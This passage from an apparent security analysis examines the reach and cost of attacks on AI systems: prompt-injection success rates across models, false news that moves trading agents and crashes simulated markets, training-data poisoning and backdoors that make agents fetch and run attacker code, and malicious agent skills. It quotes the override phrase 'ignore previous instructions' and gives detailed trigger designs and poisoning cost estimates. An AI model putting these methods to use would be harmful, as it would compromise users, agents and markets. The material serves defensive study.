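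Nobody counted how many agents visited the pages with planted injections, so the number of injections also doesn't measure their reach. Injections were less common on the 10,000 most popular sites. An attacker could reach more readers by commenting on a busy site, but visitors' comments and posts made up under 2% of the injections in the archive.

Google searched several editions of the same archive and reported similar results in April 2026. It found pranks, attempts to deter AI agents, search-engine manipulation and a small number of malicious injections, most of which appeared to be experiments by individual website authors. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google published no counts, so the increase may involve few pages. Google attributed the low level of activity to injections having been difficult to carry out and hijacked AI systems often failing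 to do what the attacker wanted. This explanation resembles Herley's condition that an attack must be profitable on average. Google expects more attacks as agents become more capable and attackers automate their work.

Another reason may be that someone who plants text on a public page doesn't know which agents will read it, what their users asked for, or which tools they have. The easiest goals to pursue are those that work with almost any agent, such as getting it to praise a product. Getting an agent to steal a particular document or approve a particular payment requires knowledge that the competitors were given.

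Both searches could also have missed the most capable attackers. They looked for familiar phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", but the most successful approach in the 2026 competition imitated the model's own reasoning and may not need one. A website can show an injection only to AI agents and hide it from the archive. Neither search covered private email, through which EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant, could be exploited. The searches therefore give a minimum for how common injections are, and the competition results are closer to a maximum for how well they work.

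### Injection rates for newer models

Developers now publish injection results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The success rate of injections against the same model can vary widely depending on the test. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the competition.

| Test of Claude Opus 4.5 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| All attempts in the 2026 competition | 0.5% |
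| Rerun of attacks that had beaten at least one model | 2.5% |
| Gray Swan's strong attacks, one attempt | 4.7% |
| Gray Swan's strong attacks, ten attempts | 33.6% |
| Gray Swan's strong attacks, 100 attempts | 63% |
| Adaptive attacker against a browser agent, no added safeguards | 8.0% |
| Adaptive attacker against a browser agent, improved safeguards | 1.4% |

The results for strong attacks come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the browser results come from Anthropic. In the browser test, an automated attacker had 100 attempts in each environment and could adjust its approach as it went.

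The result for one attempt matters most for a scalable attack. If 10,000 agents each read one injection and 4.7% of them obey, the attacker has 470 victims. The actual number may be higher or lower, since agents that run the same model and read the same text can fail together. The results for ten and 100 attempts matter more for a targeted attack, where the attacker can keep sending emails to one company until something works. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, 100 attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time. The actual rate was 63%, which suggests that the model resists some attacks however often the attacker tries.

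Newer models resist prompt injections better, at least in some settings. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment. When it operated a computer through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. For Claude Opus 5, released in July, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In a more general Gray Swan test, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

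Later system cards describe further progress. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 calls Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model up to then on an external prompt injection benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test, but is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

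These improvements shorten the useful life of an injection. In the transfer experiment, attacks that worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro worked 16% of the time on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. An attacker who wants to keep attacking users of the newest models has to repeat the up-front work of developing an injection, although older injections remain useful against agents that still run older models.

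Low scores on a fixed set of attacks may also mean only that the attacks are out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models had already saturated the commonly used robustness tests, so the tests could show little further improvement. OpenAI therefore trained a model to find new weaknesses to fix before release. An attacker with a similar system could replace much of the competitors' unpaid labour with computing time, which would lower the cost of finding new injections.

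## One false news post read by many trading agents

An attacker who plants an instruction on a public page has to guess what the agents that read it can do. A false fact avoids this problem when the agents' job is to act on what they read, as it is for trading agents. Robinhood and other stockbrokers now let customers connect an AI agent that follows the news and buys and sells shares without asking them first, so one false story about a company can reach every agent that trades its shares.

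*Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) calls this attack information injection. It gives the agent false evidence, such as a report that the police have arrested a company's chief executive, whereas a prompt injection gives it instructions. The agent then trades on the news, as its owner asked. A filter for hidden commands finds none, and a filter that checks only the wording can't tell a false report from a true one in the same style.

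The attacker in the study can only post on a public channel such as X or Reddit. He doesn't know which model the agent uses or what its instructions are, and he has no money to trade with. By contrast, hackers in 2013 had to take over the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely announce explosions at the White House. US shares lost an estimated $136 billion within three minutes.

### The test on 15 stocks

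The main test agent makes each decision with a single call to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. It receives recent prices for one stock, some statistics that traders calculate from them, a summary of its holdings and a news feed. It replies with an action (buy, sell or hold) and a number of shares. Wang and Saxena added a false item to the feed and compared the agent's decision with the one it made without the item. They counted the attack as a success if the action or the number of shares changed.

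The study uses 62 templates for false news items, of which 25 cover five techniques: a single false fact, a vague claim about the market's mood, one-sided evidence, a fake panel of statistics, and several supposed sources that agree. The other 37 imitate events that move share prices, such as takeovers and regulators' decisions. Including follow-up tests, the study covers about 10,000 decisions on 15 US stocks. In 150 runs without a false item, the agent never changed its decision, so random variation doesn't explain the results.

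False information changed the decision 62% of the time, and injected instructions did so 14% of the time. Two templates of about 30 words succeeded in all ten runs on all 15 stocks. One reported the chief executive's arrest, and the other reported that the finance chief had resigned after admitting to inflated revenue.

The gap between 62% and 14% is partly due to the choice of attacks. The instructions were fixed texts of familiar kinds, whereas competitors in Gray Swan's contests could revise theirs until something worked. A quarter of the instructions called for misusing tools that this agent didn't have, and without those the 14% rises to 16%. Most owners would want the agent to react to the news if it were true, so the 62% measures how readily the agent acts on unverified news. The attacker also has a good deal of control over the direction of the change. For the templates that imitate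 events, 87% of the changed decisions went the way he intended.

Removing either the named source or the sign of urgency from the arrest report cut its success rate from 100% to 0%, although the claim stayed the same. Wang and Saxena conclude that the agent responds to surface signs of credibility. The result comes from one template on one stock, with five runs per variant, so it is suggestive at best. The agent's reliance on these signs offers little protection, because an attacker can easily include a source and an urgent tone.

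The attack's success also depended on the stock and on what the agent would otherwise have done. Average success ranged from 34% for Microsoft shares to 87% for Amazon. The fake statistics worked 91% of the time when the agent would otherwise have done nothing, but only 12% of the time when it was about to buy. When the agent already owned the stock, it sold regardless of the post.

Larger models were only somewhat more resistant. Five of the strongest templates had a success rate of 65% against GPT-4o-mini, 44% against GPT-4o and 45% against GPT-5. In another test, false items that looked like ordinary headlines changed the decisions of four models from three companies in 46–72% of trials. All of these models are older than the best now available.

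### What 1,000 deceived agents would do

Writing a false post with a language model costs less than a cent, and publishing it costs nothing. The fixed cost is therefore close to zero, and so is the marginal cost of reaching another agent. Wang and Saxena estimate that each deceived agent places about $16,000 of orders, so N agents place

total orders = N × $16,000

For 1,000 agents that comes to $16 million, and the attacker pays no more than he would to deceive one.

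The $16,000 estimate comes from a simulation that replayed two months of real prices for six stocks. Each agent had $10,000 and could borrow another $10,000, and false good news made it spend about 80% of the total. An owner who entrusts more money to an agent exposes more. The estimate applies only to buying. A false arrest report makes agents sell or stay out of the market, and how much they sell depends on what they hold.

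The $16 million is also not a loss. Agents that received repeated false good news ended the two months $1,309 better off on average than they would have been without it, mostly because one of the six stocks did very well. Agents that received repeated false bad news ended $309 worse off. The attacker makes money only if he trades ahead of the agents, which takes capital and a brokerage account that the study's attacker lacks. Wang and Saxena roughly estimate that profit at $10 per agent, or $10,000 for 1,000 agents.

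Multiplying by N assumes that every agent reads the post, runs a similar model and starts from a similar position. If only half of the 1,000 agents read it and 62% of those act on it, 310 agents place about $5 million of orders. The attack scales across agents more easily than across companies. A post about one company changed decisions about another only 7% of the time, so an attacker would need a separate post for each stock.

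The agents' similarity affects the worst case more than the average. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 62% chance of acting on a post. If their responses are independent, the number of victims will nearly always be between 590 and 650. If the agents are identical copies in identical positions, there is a 62% chance that all 1,000 act on the post and a 38% chance that none do. The average is 620 victims in both cases, but only the identical agents are likely to place the full $16 million of orders at once.

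### From single agents to a market

Wang and Saxena tested agents one at a time and did not observe a market. *Agentic Trading*, a May 2026 survey, noted a lack of studies on how many agents together affect a market. In a companion paper, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), Wang and Saxena simulate a market with many agents. They first gave three newer models a false report that regulators were investigating a company. GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77% of cases, and DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold in all of them. Nearly every sale was of the entire holding.

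Up to 800 simulated agents, which made decisions as these models had, then traded one $100 stock. Each agent held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes. With 100 DeepSeek agents, the false headline caused a crash (a fall to at least 5% below the stock's true value) in 2% of runs. It caused a crash in 92% of runs with 200 agents and in every run with 300 or more.

The 200 agents held only 60,000 shares between them. In the same market, an ordinary sale of 120,000 shares over ten minutes lowered the price by just 2.6%. The agents did more damage with fewer shares because they all sold everything within four minutes, faster than buyers could respond. The harm therefore doesn't grow in proportion to the number of victims, so a cost per victim can't measure it. The first 100 victims have little effect on the price, but another 200 make a crash almost certain.

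The table shows how often the headline caused a crash when Wang and Saxena made the agents less alike.

| Simulated agents | Runs with a crash, 200 agents | Runs with a crash, 400 agents |
|---|---|---|
| All DeepSeek, same four-minute cycle | 93% | 100% |
| Three models mixed | 92% | 100% |
| Five different investor personalities | 4% | 100% |
| Headline reaches only half | 0% | 100% |
| Decision cycles from one to ten minutes | 0% | 13% |

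Mixing models barely helped, because all three sell on this headline. Varying the timing helped most, although 600 agents on varied cycles still caused a crash in 97% of runs. The simulated stock is thinly traded, and a deeper market takes more agents to crash. With five times the depth, 1,500 agents caused a crash in every run. Those 1,500 agents equal about 1% of the more than 150,000 agent-run accounts that Robinhood had reported by September 2026, but all 1,500 would have to trade the same stock on the same model's decisions.

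A mix of models can still protect a market when they respond differently to the same news. Wang and Saxena replayed the 2013 White House hoax and a 2023 hoax about an explosion at the Pentagon. DeepSeek and Gemini sold in at least 90% of decisions. Luna held in 318 of 324 decisions and nearly always replied that the news needed confirmation.

### The argument about monoculture

Security researchers have long worried about large numbers of computers that share one weakness. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) made the best-known case. It was a report for a trade association that had warned about software monopolies during the US antitrust case against Microsoft. Windows then accounted for 94% of consumer operating systems sold in the United States. The report argued that computer worms spread quickly because the people who wrote them didn't have to guess what the next machine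 was running.

Geer and colleagues distinguished redundancy from diversification. A spare computer helps when the first one breaks down by chance, but not when an attack works on both. They therefore proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a critical industry or a government. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* applies the same reasoning to AI programs that watch for attacks, because programs that use the same underlying model share its blind spots, and adding more copies doesn't help.

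Schneier (2010), who co-wrote the report, later qualified the argument in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*. He points out that computers with the same operating system still differ in their settings, updates and surrounding networks. The Storm worm infected at most ten million of more than a billion possible victims. Diversity also costs money and requires expertise, and using two systems is little better than using one. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, argue that a monoculture can be a sensible defence if it comes with automated diversity, such as the shuffling of each machine's memory layout described earlier.

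### Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

Buying from several AI companies provides diversification only if their models fail in different ways. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even when they came from different companies.

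Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so 33% is a low baseline. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) corrects for this in a study of 38 models. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared failure averaged 0.17 for the pairs of models whose writing was most alike in structure and 0.09 for the least alike. By this measure, different models share some mistakes, but far from all of them.

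The models' errors were much more strongly correlated in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with 0.1–0.3 among human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, since a surprising event makes everyone wrong in the same direction.

These studies measure ordinary mistakes, while *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) measures shared weakness to attack. It counts how many different attacks it takes to break a given share of a group of models. If three inputs together fool 17 of 20 models, the group's score at 85% coverage is 3/20, or 0.15, and a lower score means more weakness in common. In a handwritten-digit recognition experiment, training 20 models on one teacher's answers lowered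 the score without making the individual models noticeably easier to fool, so testing each model separately would miss this kind of risk. Groups of language models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 or Claude Opus 4.6 also scored lower than the models they were built from.

For trading, Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, separate an agent's response to a wrong price from the rest of its behaviour. If the remaining behaviour has variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ between agents, the variance of the average over N agents is

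(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Only the first term shrinks as more agents join. Across the seven models tested, the second term was about half the variance of a single model, so even an unlimited number of such agents would cancel out only about half of that variance. More capable models behaved more alike. Sharing a provider made no significant difference, whereas Kim and colleagues found it raised agreement on errors by two to seven percentage points. With only 21 pairs of models, Ross and colleagues could easily have missed an effect that small.

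Similar behaviour isn't always harmful. In Ross and colleagues' simulated market, adding AI traders with accurate information brought prices closer to the true value, but when all of them read the same false commentary, pricing errors rose to five to seven times those in a market of random traders.

### Reducing the number who fall together

Since different models may act on the same lie, checking the news can protect more agents than changing the model. In the companion simulation, requiring a second source eliminated the false headline's effect. But the check has to work for nearly all agents. When it failed for a random quarter of 800 agents, the market still crashed in at least 80% of runs, because 200 agents are enough to cause a crash. The check would also fail if the second outlet merely copied the first.

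Dividing the work within one trading system helped too. Wang and Saxena had three analyst agents report to a fourth, which combined their assessments before a trader acted. This reduced the success rate of false posts from 75% to 9%, even though all three analysts read the same feed. When the analysts debated instead, the rate was 74%, because the discussion tended to lead them to agree on the false story.

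A broker can also limit the damage without judging whether a story is true, by freezing the agents' orders for ten minutes after a sharp fall. In the simulation with 400 agents, this reduced the average drop from about 9.6% to 1.1%. But the rule also halted trading unnecessarily, on average 0.6 times in a calm hour with 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times with 400 Gemini agents.

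## How a few hundred documents can poison a model with many users

Malicious text in a model's training data can affect anyone who later uses the model, whereas a false news post can deceive only the agents that read it. In October 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute published an experiment in which the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage of the training data. Researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the data. This made large models seem safe, because even a tiny percentage of the largest datasets is more text than most attackers could place.

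### The 250-document experiment

For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that makes efficient use of computing power, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount of text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data, and trained three models for each of the 24 combinations of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents.

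Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A model that learns this pattern writes normally until the trigger appears, then produces gibberish. The team chose this backdoor because they could measure it straight after pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Many backdoors that would do more harm can be measured only after further training.

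The team gave the models 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity, or unpredictability, of the text they generated. A rise of more than 50 meant noticeably worse text. The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it raised perplexity by more than 200 at every size.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the training data for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter model. The largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not weaken the attack. The backdoor appeared once a model had trained on roughly 100 to 250 poisoned documents, regardless of the model's size.

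Two further tests showed the same pattern. In one, the team taught a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, they poisoned fine-tuning, a later stage in which developers train a model on a smaller set of examples. A Llama model learned to comply with harmful requests when they contained a trigger, and increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

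Once the German backdoor worked almost every time, the team continued training on clean text, and the backdoor's success rate slowly fell. How quickly it fell depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier data, but they could not establish why. They did not run this test on the gibberish backdoor or check whether either pretraining backdoor survives the instruction and safety training that turns a raw model into a product.

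### Why a fixed count matters for cost

Earlier experiments had typically poisoned 0.1% of the training data. At that rate, and with documents of the same average length, an attacker would need about 7,000 documents for the 600-million-parameter model, 155,000 for the 13-billion-parameter one, and nine million for a dataset of 15 trillion tokens. If the number of documents needed doesn't grow with the dataset, 250 are enough in all three cases.

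Larger models also tend to have more users, which spreads the attacker's fixed cost over more people. Each additional user costs the attacker almost nothing, because the developer delivers the poisoned model. A $2,000 attack costs 0.2 cents per person if it reaches a million people and 0.002 cents if it reaches 100 million.

Anthropic nevertheless argues that the finding helps defenders more than attackers. The attacker's main obstacle is getting documents into the training data, not writing 250 of them, and an attacker with one guaranteed page there could make that page longer. The attacker also has to choose the poison first, and the developer can then inspect both the data and the finished model.

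### What it costs to get into the data

The best-known price for getting poisoned data into a training set is $60 a year, from *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023). The paper examines datasets that list the web addresses of captioned images instead of storing the images, so each developer has to download them again. Some of those addresses belonged to expired domains, which anyone could buy and fill with different images. For that $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million images, which is about 40,000 images at roughly 0.15 cents each.

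In a simulated attack, 1,000 poisoned images made a model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. The researchers also bought some of the domains and counted more than 800 dataset downloads that a real attacker could have poisoned. They looked for signs that anyone had already done this and found none.

The second method used Wikipedia, whose editors usually remove vandalism within minutes. Developers train on periodic copies of the encyclopedia, which were made on a predictable schedule. An attacker could therefore make a false edit just before a copy was made, and the edit would stay in that copy permanently, even after editors removed it from the site. Both estimates are now mainly of historical interest because six of the ten datasets adopted a check that detects altered images, and Wikipedia makes up only a small part of modern training data (0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3,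 a large open dataset).

Most of the rest comes from ordinary websites, many of which let visitors post comments. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (July 2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues estimated how often such a comment would end up in training data. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies nearly all the documents in several open datasets, and found comments on 3.4% of the pages.

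To avoid harming real websites, they replaced comments in stored copies of the pages with their own text, a question and answer of about 38 words. They then processed the pages as a developer would. Software that extracts the plain text kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Three filters followed: 28.8% of the pages passed a set of rules against junk text, 40.4% of the remainder passed a test for English, and 47.1% of what was left passed a quality test. Together the filters let through 5.5%. The whole chain is

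3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5% ≈ 0.13%

An attacker who wants 250 poisoned pages in the final dataset would therefore have to try about 190,000 pages (250 ÷ 0.0013). If each automated attempt costs one cent, a figure assumed for illustration, the total is about $1,900.

Most of those 190,000 attempts would fail because the page has no comments. An attacker who could recognise such pages in advance would need to post only about 6,300 comments. Choosing pages in English would reduce the number further. Graf and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the comments over several rounds to get past the filters, but the comments did not survive significantly more often.

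Other parts of the estimate are too favourable to the attacker. In a larger sample of pages with comments, only about 23% allowed posting without an account. An attacker limited to those pages would have to try about 820,000 pages instead of 190,000. The researchers posted nothing on live websites, so they could not measure how many comments a spam filter or moderator would delete before the archive copied the page. Companies may also use different crawlers and filters from the ones in the study.

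Stricter default settings in website software, such as requiring an account to comment, are one way to make poisoning harder for every attacker. WordPress runs on 85% of the pages with comments, so changing its defaults would close many pages to attackers at once. Advertisements are useless for poisoning because the archive saves pages before the adverts load. Graf and colleagues found no text adverts in more than a million advertising slots.

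### What poisoned comments do to a model

Graf and colleagues also trained models with between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters on comments that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus and Pfizer over Moderna. After pretraining, they measured how often each model preferred a statement in favour of the attacker's company to the same statement with the names swapped. They then gave the models instruction tuning, in which a model learns from clean examples how to answer users, and repeated the test. The table shows the results when poison made up 0.1% of the training tokens.

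| Model size (parameters) | Shift towards the attacker's company after pretraining | Shift after instruction tuning | Share of the shift that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 points | 5.6 points | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 points | 4.9 points | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 points | 0.9 points | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 points | 2.6 points | 14% |

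Pretraining shifted all the models by about the same amount, but instruction tuning removed more of the effect in the larger ones. The test used only 20 questions for each pair of companies, so the difference between 0.9 and 2.6 points means little. The comments also looked like chat transcripts, which a developer could easily filter out. Without the speaker labels, the effect on the largest model disappeared after instruction tuning.

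One hundredth as much poisoned data still shifted the largest model by 11.2 points after pretraining and 2.3 points after tuning. Even this smallest dose was about 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments of the length used in the filtering test.

### Do the two results fit together?

Graf and colleagues use the 250-document result from Souly and colleagues as their target, but the two studies involved different kinds of text. Souly and colleagues needed 250 documents, averaging 1,680 tokens each, to make a model produce gibberish. Graf and colleagues measured how often short, readable comments survived, and a quality filter may well remove more gibberish than readable comments. The two results together therefore do not show that 190,000 attempts on web pages would plant a backdoor in any model.

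Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested this step on pages that had already passed the filters. Gibberish survived in 1.2% of them and false claims in 65.3%. Harmful answers to dangerous questions survived in 70% of cases, but the accompanying trigger phrase survived in only 6.7%. If a developer rewrites everything, an attacker who wants 250 gibberish documents in the dataset has to try more than 15 million pages, compared with about 285,000 for 250 false claims.

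Nobody has shown that 250 false claims are enough, though. In experiments described in *Believe It or Not* (2025), already trained models were trained further on synthetic documents stating a false fact. The models typically began to accept the fact after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and less plausible facts needed more. Getting that many past filtering and rewriting would take roughly 2.3 million to 11 million attempts. This is only a rough guide, because a full document carries more information than a comment, and text added at the end of training may affect a model differently from text scattered through pretraining.

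A fixed count may still apply to false claims. Graf and colleagues compared models at the same percentage of poison, so the larger models trained on more of it. But some of their models trained on similar amounts. One with 65 million parameters and one with 709 million each trained on between 260,000 and 290,000 poisoned tokens, because the percentage was ten times as high for the smaller model. Pretraining shifted them by 9.5 and 11.1 points. Another pair, trained on 520,000 and 600,000 poisoned tokens, differed more, with shifts of 11.2 and 16.0 points. These results somewhat support a fixed count before instruction tuning, but after tuning the first pair's shifts were 5.5 and 1.5 points.

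Changing a model's answer is also easier than changing what the model does with it. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on 1,000 statements per false fact, such as that Berlin is the capital of France. When asked directly, the models favoured the false capital in 96–100% of cases. The researchers then used the models' yes-or-no answers to pick a capital from eight cards. They picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often with the poisoned models than with models trained on the true statements. The poisoned models also led to more errors of other kinds, so counting only the intended falsehood would underestimate the harm.

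### Backdoors that do more than produce gibberish

Poisoning is more serious when the model is an agent that runs commands on its user's computer. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned the pretraining data of three models with up to four billion parameters, then trained the models on clean data to act as agents. The models learned from the poisoned data to download and run a program from the attacker's server whenever a trigger appeared. The attacker can replace that program at any time, so the backdoor can stay useful long after training.

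Poisoning 0.1% of the data took about 500,000 documents. Given 32 attempts at each prompt, the largest agent issued the command at least once on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was an ordinary file path containing a company's name, and on 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of characters. It almost never issued the command without a trigger, and it performed as well as a clean model on normal tasks.

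With 2,500 documents, ten times the number that was enough for gibberish, the backdoor worked on only 1.4% of prompts in a single training run with the rare trigger. The rate was 0.8% in a run with 20 times as many documents, so the exact numbers are mostly noise. Hu and colleagues did not test the file-path trigger, which might have worked better, with so few documents.

Planting this kind of behaviour through fine-tuning also seems to take more poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 attempts to plant a hidden action in a four-billion-parameter agent. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the training data, but no attempt succeeded with fewer than 750, and success became common only at about 1,000.

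The two pretraining studies found opposite effects of model size. Graf and colleagues found that instruction tuning removed more of the poison's effect from larger models. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the file-path backdoor survived the same kind of training and grew stronger with size, rising from 13.1% of prompts in the smallest model to 51.9% and then 92.7% in larger ones. Differences between the planted behaviours may explain this. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training teaches an agent how to use its tools without ever correcting a false rule about one unusual situation. The preference between two companies that Graf and colleagues studied is vaguer, and ordinary conversations may push it back towards neutral. Neither trend necessarily holds for models hundreds of times larger.

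### What limits the reach

A poisoned model may have 100 million users, but a backdoor reaches only those who meet its trigger. The number of victims is

victims = users × share who meet the trigger × success rate

If a model has 100 million users, one in 10,000 meets the trigger, and the backdoor works 1% of the time, the attack has 100 victims. An attacker who chooses a rare string as the trigger can keep the backdoor hidden during testing, but has to put the string in front of people's agents, for instance on web pages, so the attack's reach is limited in the same way as a prompt injection's. An ordinary trigger, such as a common file path, doesn't require this effort because it is already on the victim's computer.

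A poisoned model can make false claims without a trigger. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on 100 passages from misleading Facebook posts that blamed Australia's 2019–20 bushfires on arsonists. In 15 of 36 answers about the fires, the model then asserted that police had arrested people for arson, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Thirteen of those 15 answers were to questions that had not mentioned arson. But the passages made up 1.76% of the training tokens, a far larger share than an outsider could expect to achieve.

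Delay also limits the attacker, because a comment posted today cannot change a model that already exists. An archive has to copy the page, and a developer has to include it in a dataset, then train and release a new model. During those months the attacker can't test whether the poison works, and the developer can change its filters. But several developers may use the same archive, so a single page can end up in more than one company's models without extra work by the attacker. If a developer discovers the poison only after release, it may have to retrain the model from scratch to remove it.

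No public experiment has tested this kind of poisoning on the most capable models. The largest models in these pretraining experiments had 13 billion parameters in the tests on gibberish, four billion in those on agent commands and 1.3 billion in those on company preferences. The 13-billion-parameter models were trained on 260 billion tokens, and a dataset of 15 trillion tokens is about 58 times larger. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays fixed for larger models or more harmful behaviour. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) reviews the evidence on hidden backdoors in agents and warns against treating a chain of separate laboratory results as if someone had carried out the whole attack. He found no public record, up to August 2026, of an attack in which a dormant backdoor caused widespread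 destruction.

### Attempts outside the laboratory

Most documented successes at feeding false claims to AI models probably depended on live web searches rather than training. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers that discusses how to corrupt AI data. Coordinated posts once led DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to report that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Such a summary draws on pages the system has just retrieved, so the falsehood can disappear when the search results change.

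In a case from Armenia, it is less clear how false information reached the chatbots. In March 2026, fake videos showed foreign rock stars criticising the country's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan. *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia* (Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan, 2026) describes a later test in which the journalists asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude, in three languages, whether internationally known artists had criticised him. Of the 24 answers, 11 were yes. The journalists did not separate what the models had learned in training from what they found online, and a few of the answers may have had other causes.

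The think tank Demos ran a larger test of how chatbots respond to claims from a Russian propaganda organisation. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the study, Demos collected 3,000 answers from five models. About one in six supported or amplified the claims, 31% repeated them without mentioning their origin, and 52% rejected them. Demos particularly highlights false material on credible-looking websites, which chatbots find when they search.

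The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, appears to target the data used to train language models. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a model whose developers excluded the network from their data, reports that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently more for language models than for human readers. The paper also cites an audit in which ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false stories in about a third of their answers. The audit doesn't show how much of this repetition came from training.

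Brandizzi, in *The Digital Poisoners*, found about 29,000 documents from the network in Nemotron, a training dataset from the chip company NVIDIA. About 22,000 of them were in the part that NVIDIA had rated as high quality. The 29,000 documents are more than 100 times the number in Souly and colleagues' experiment, but they cover many different stories and contain no hidden trigger. Nobody has measured their effect on a model.

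The best evidence that outsiders can influence commercial models through training data concerns ordinary state media. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched training data, ran pretraining experiments and tested commercial models. They found that models describe governments more favourably in the languages of countries with less media freedom, and traced the effect in detail for China. They tested the commercial models in 2023 and 2024. Messing, a co-author, has since found that newer models can complete memorised phrases from state media more often than the older ones.

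State media supplies far more text than 250 documents. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) describes a collection of 118 million state-media articles from FineWeb, a public training dataset, or almost 870,000 per country on average. A private attacker could hardly afford to produce that much, but a government that already pays for newspapers and broadcasters to reach its own citizens influences foreign AI models at no extra cost.

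## Malicious skills and packages installed by AI agents

A malicious skill or package can do damage on the day someone installs it, whereas poisoned training data may take months to reach anyone. A package is ready-made code that programmers, and increasingly their AI agents, download from a public registry such as npm (for JavaScript) or PyPI (for Python). A skill is a set of instructions, sometimes with code, that gives an agent a new ability, such as designing web pages. The agent follows a skill's instructions about as readily as its user's requests, so an attacker who writes a malicious skill can exploit anything the agent has access to.

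Attackers get these components onto people's computers either by publishing a new one and persuading people to install it, or by taking over one that already has users. A new component takes little effort to make but starts with no users. To take over an existing one, the attacker must first find a way to compromise it, but then gains users that someone else spent years attracting. In both cases the registry delivers the component, and each additional installation takes the attacker almost no effort.

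### A fake skill that passed its security checks

In June 2026 the security company AIR tried the first route with a harmless skill of its own. According to The Hacker News (2026), AIR presented the skill as a way to build a web page with Stitch, a Google design tool, and aimed it at people without technical training.

To make its skill look trustworthy, AIR submitted it to a popular repository, or code collection, on the code-sharing site GitHub. The repository held 156 skills and had about 36,000 stars, which users give to projects they like. Its maintainers accepted the skill after a few days. AIR then ran an Instagram advertisement aimed at marketers, salespeople and designers.

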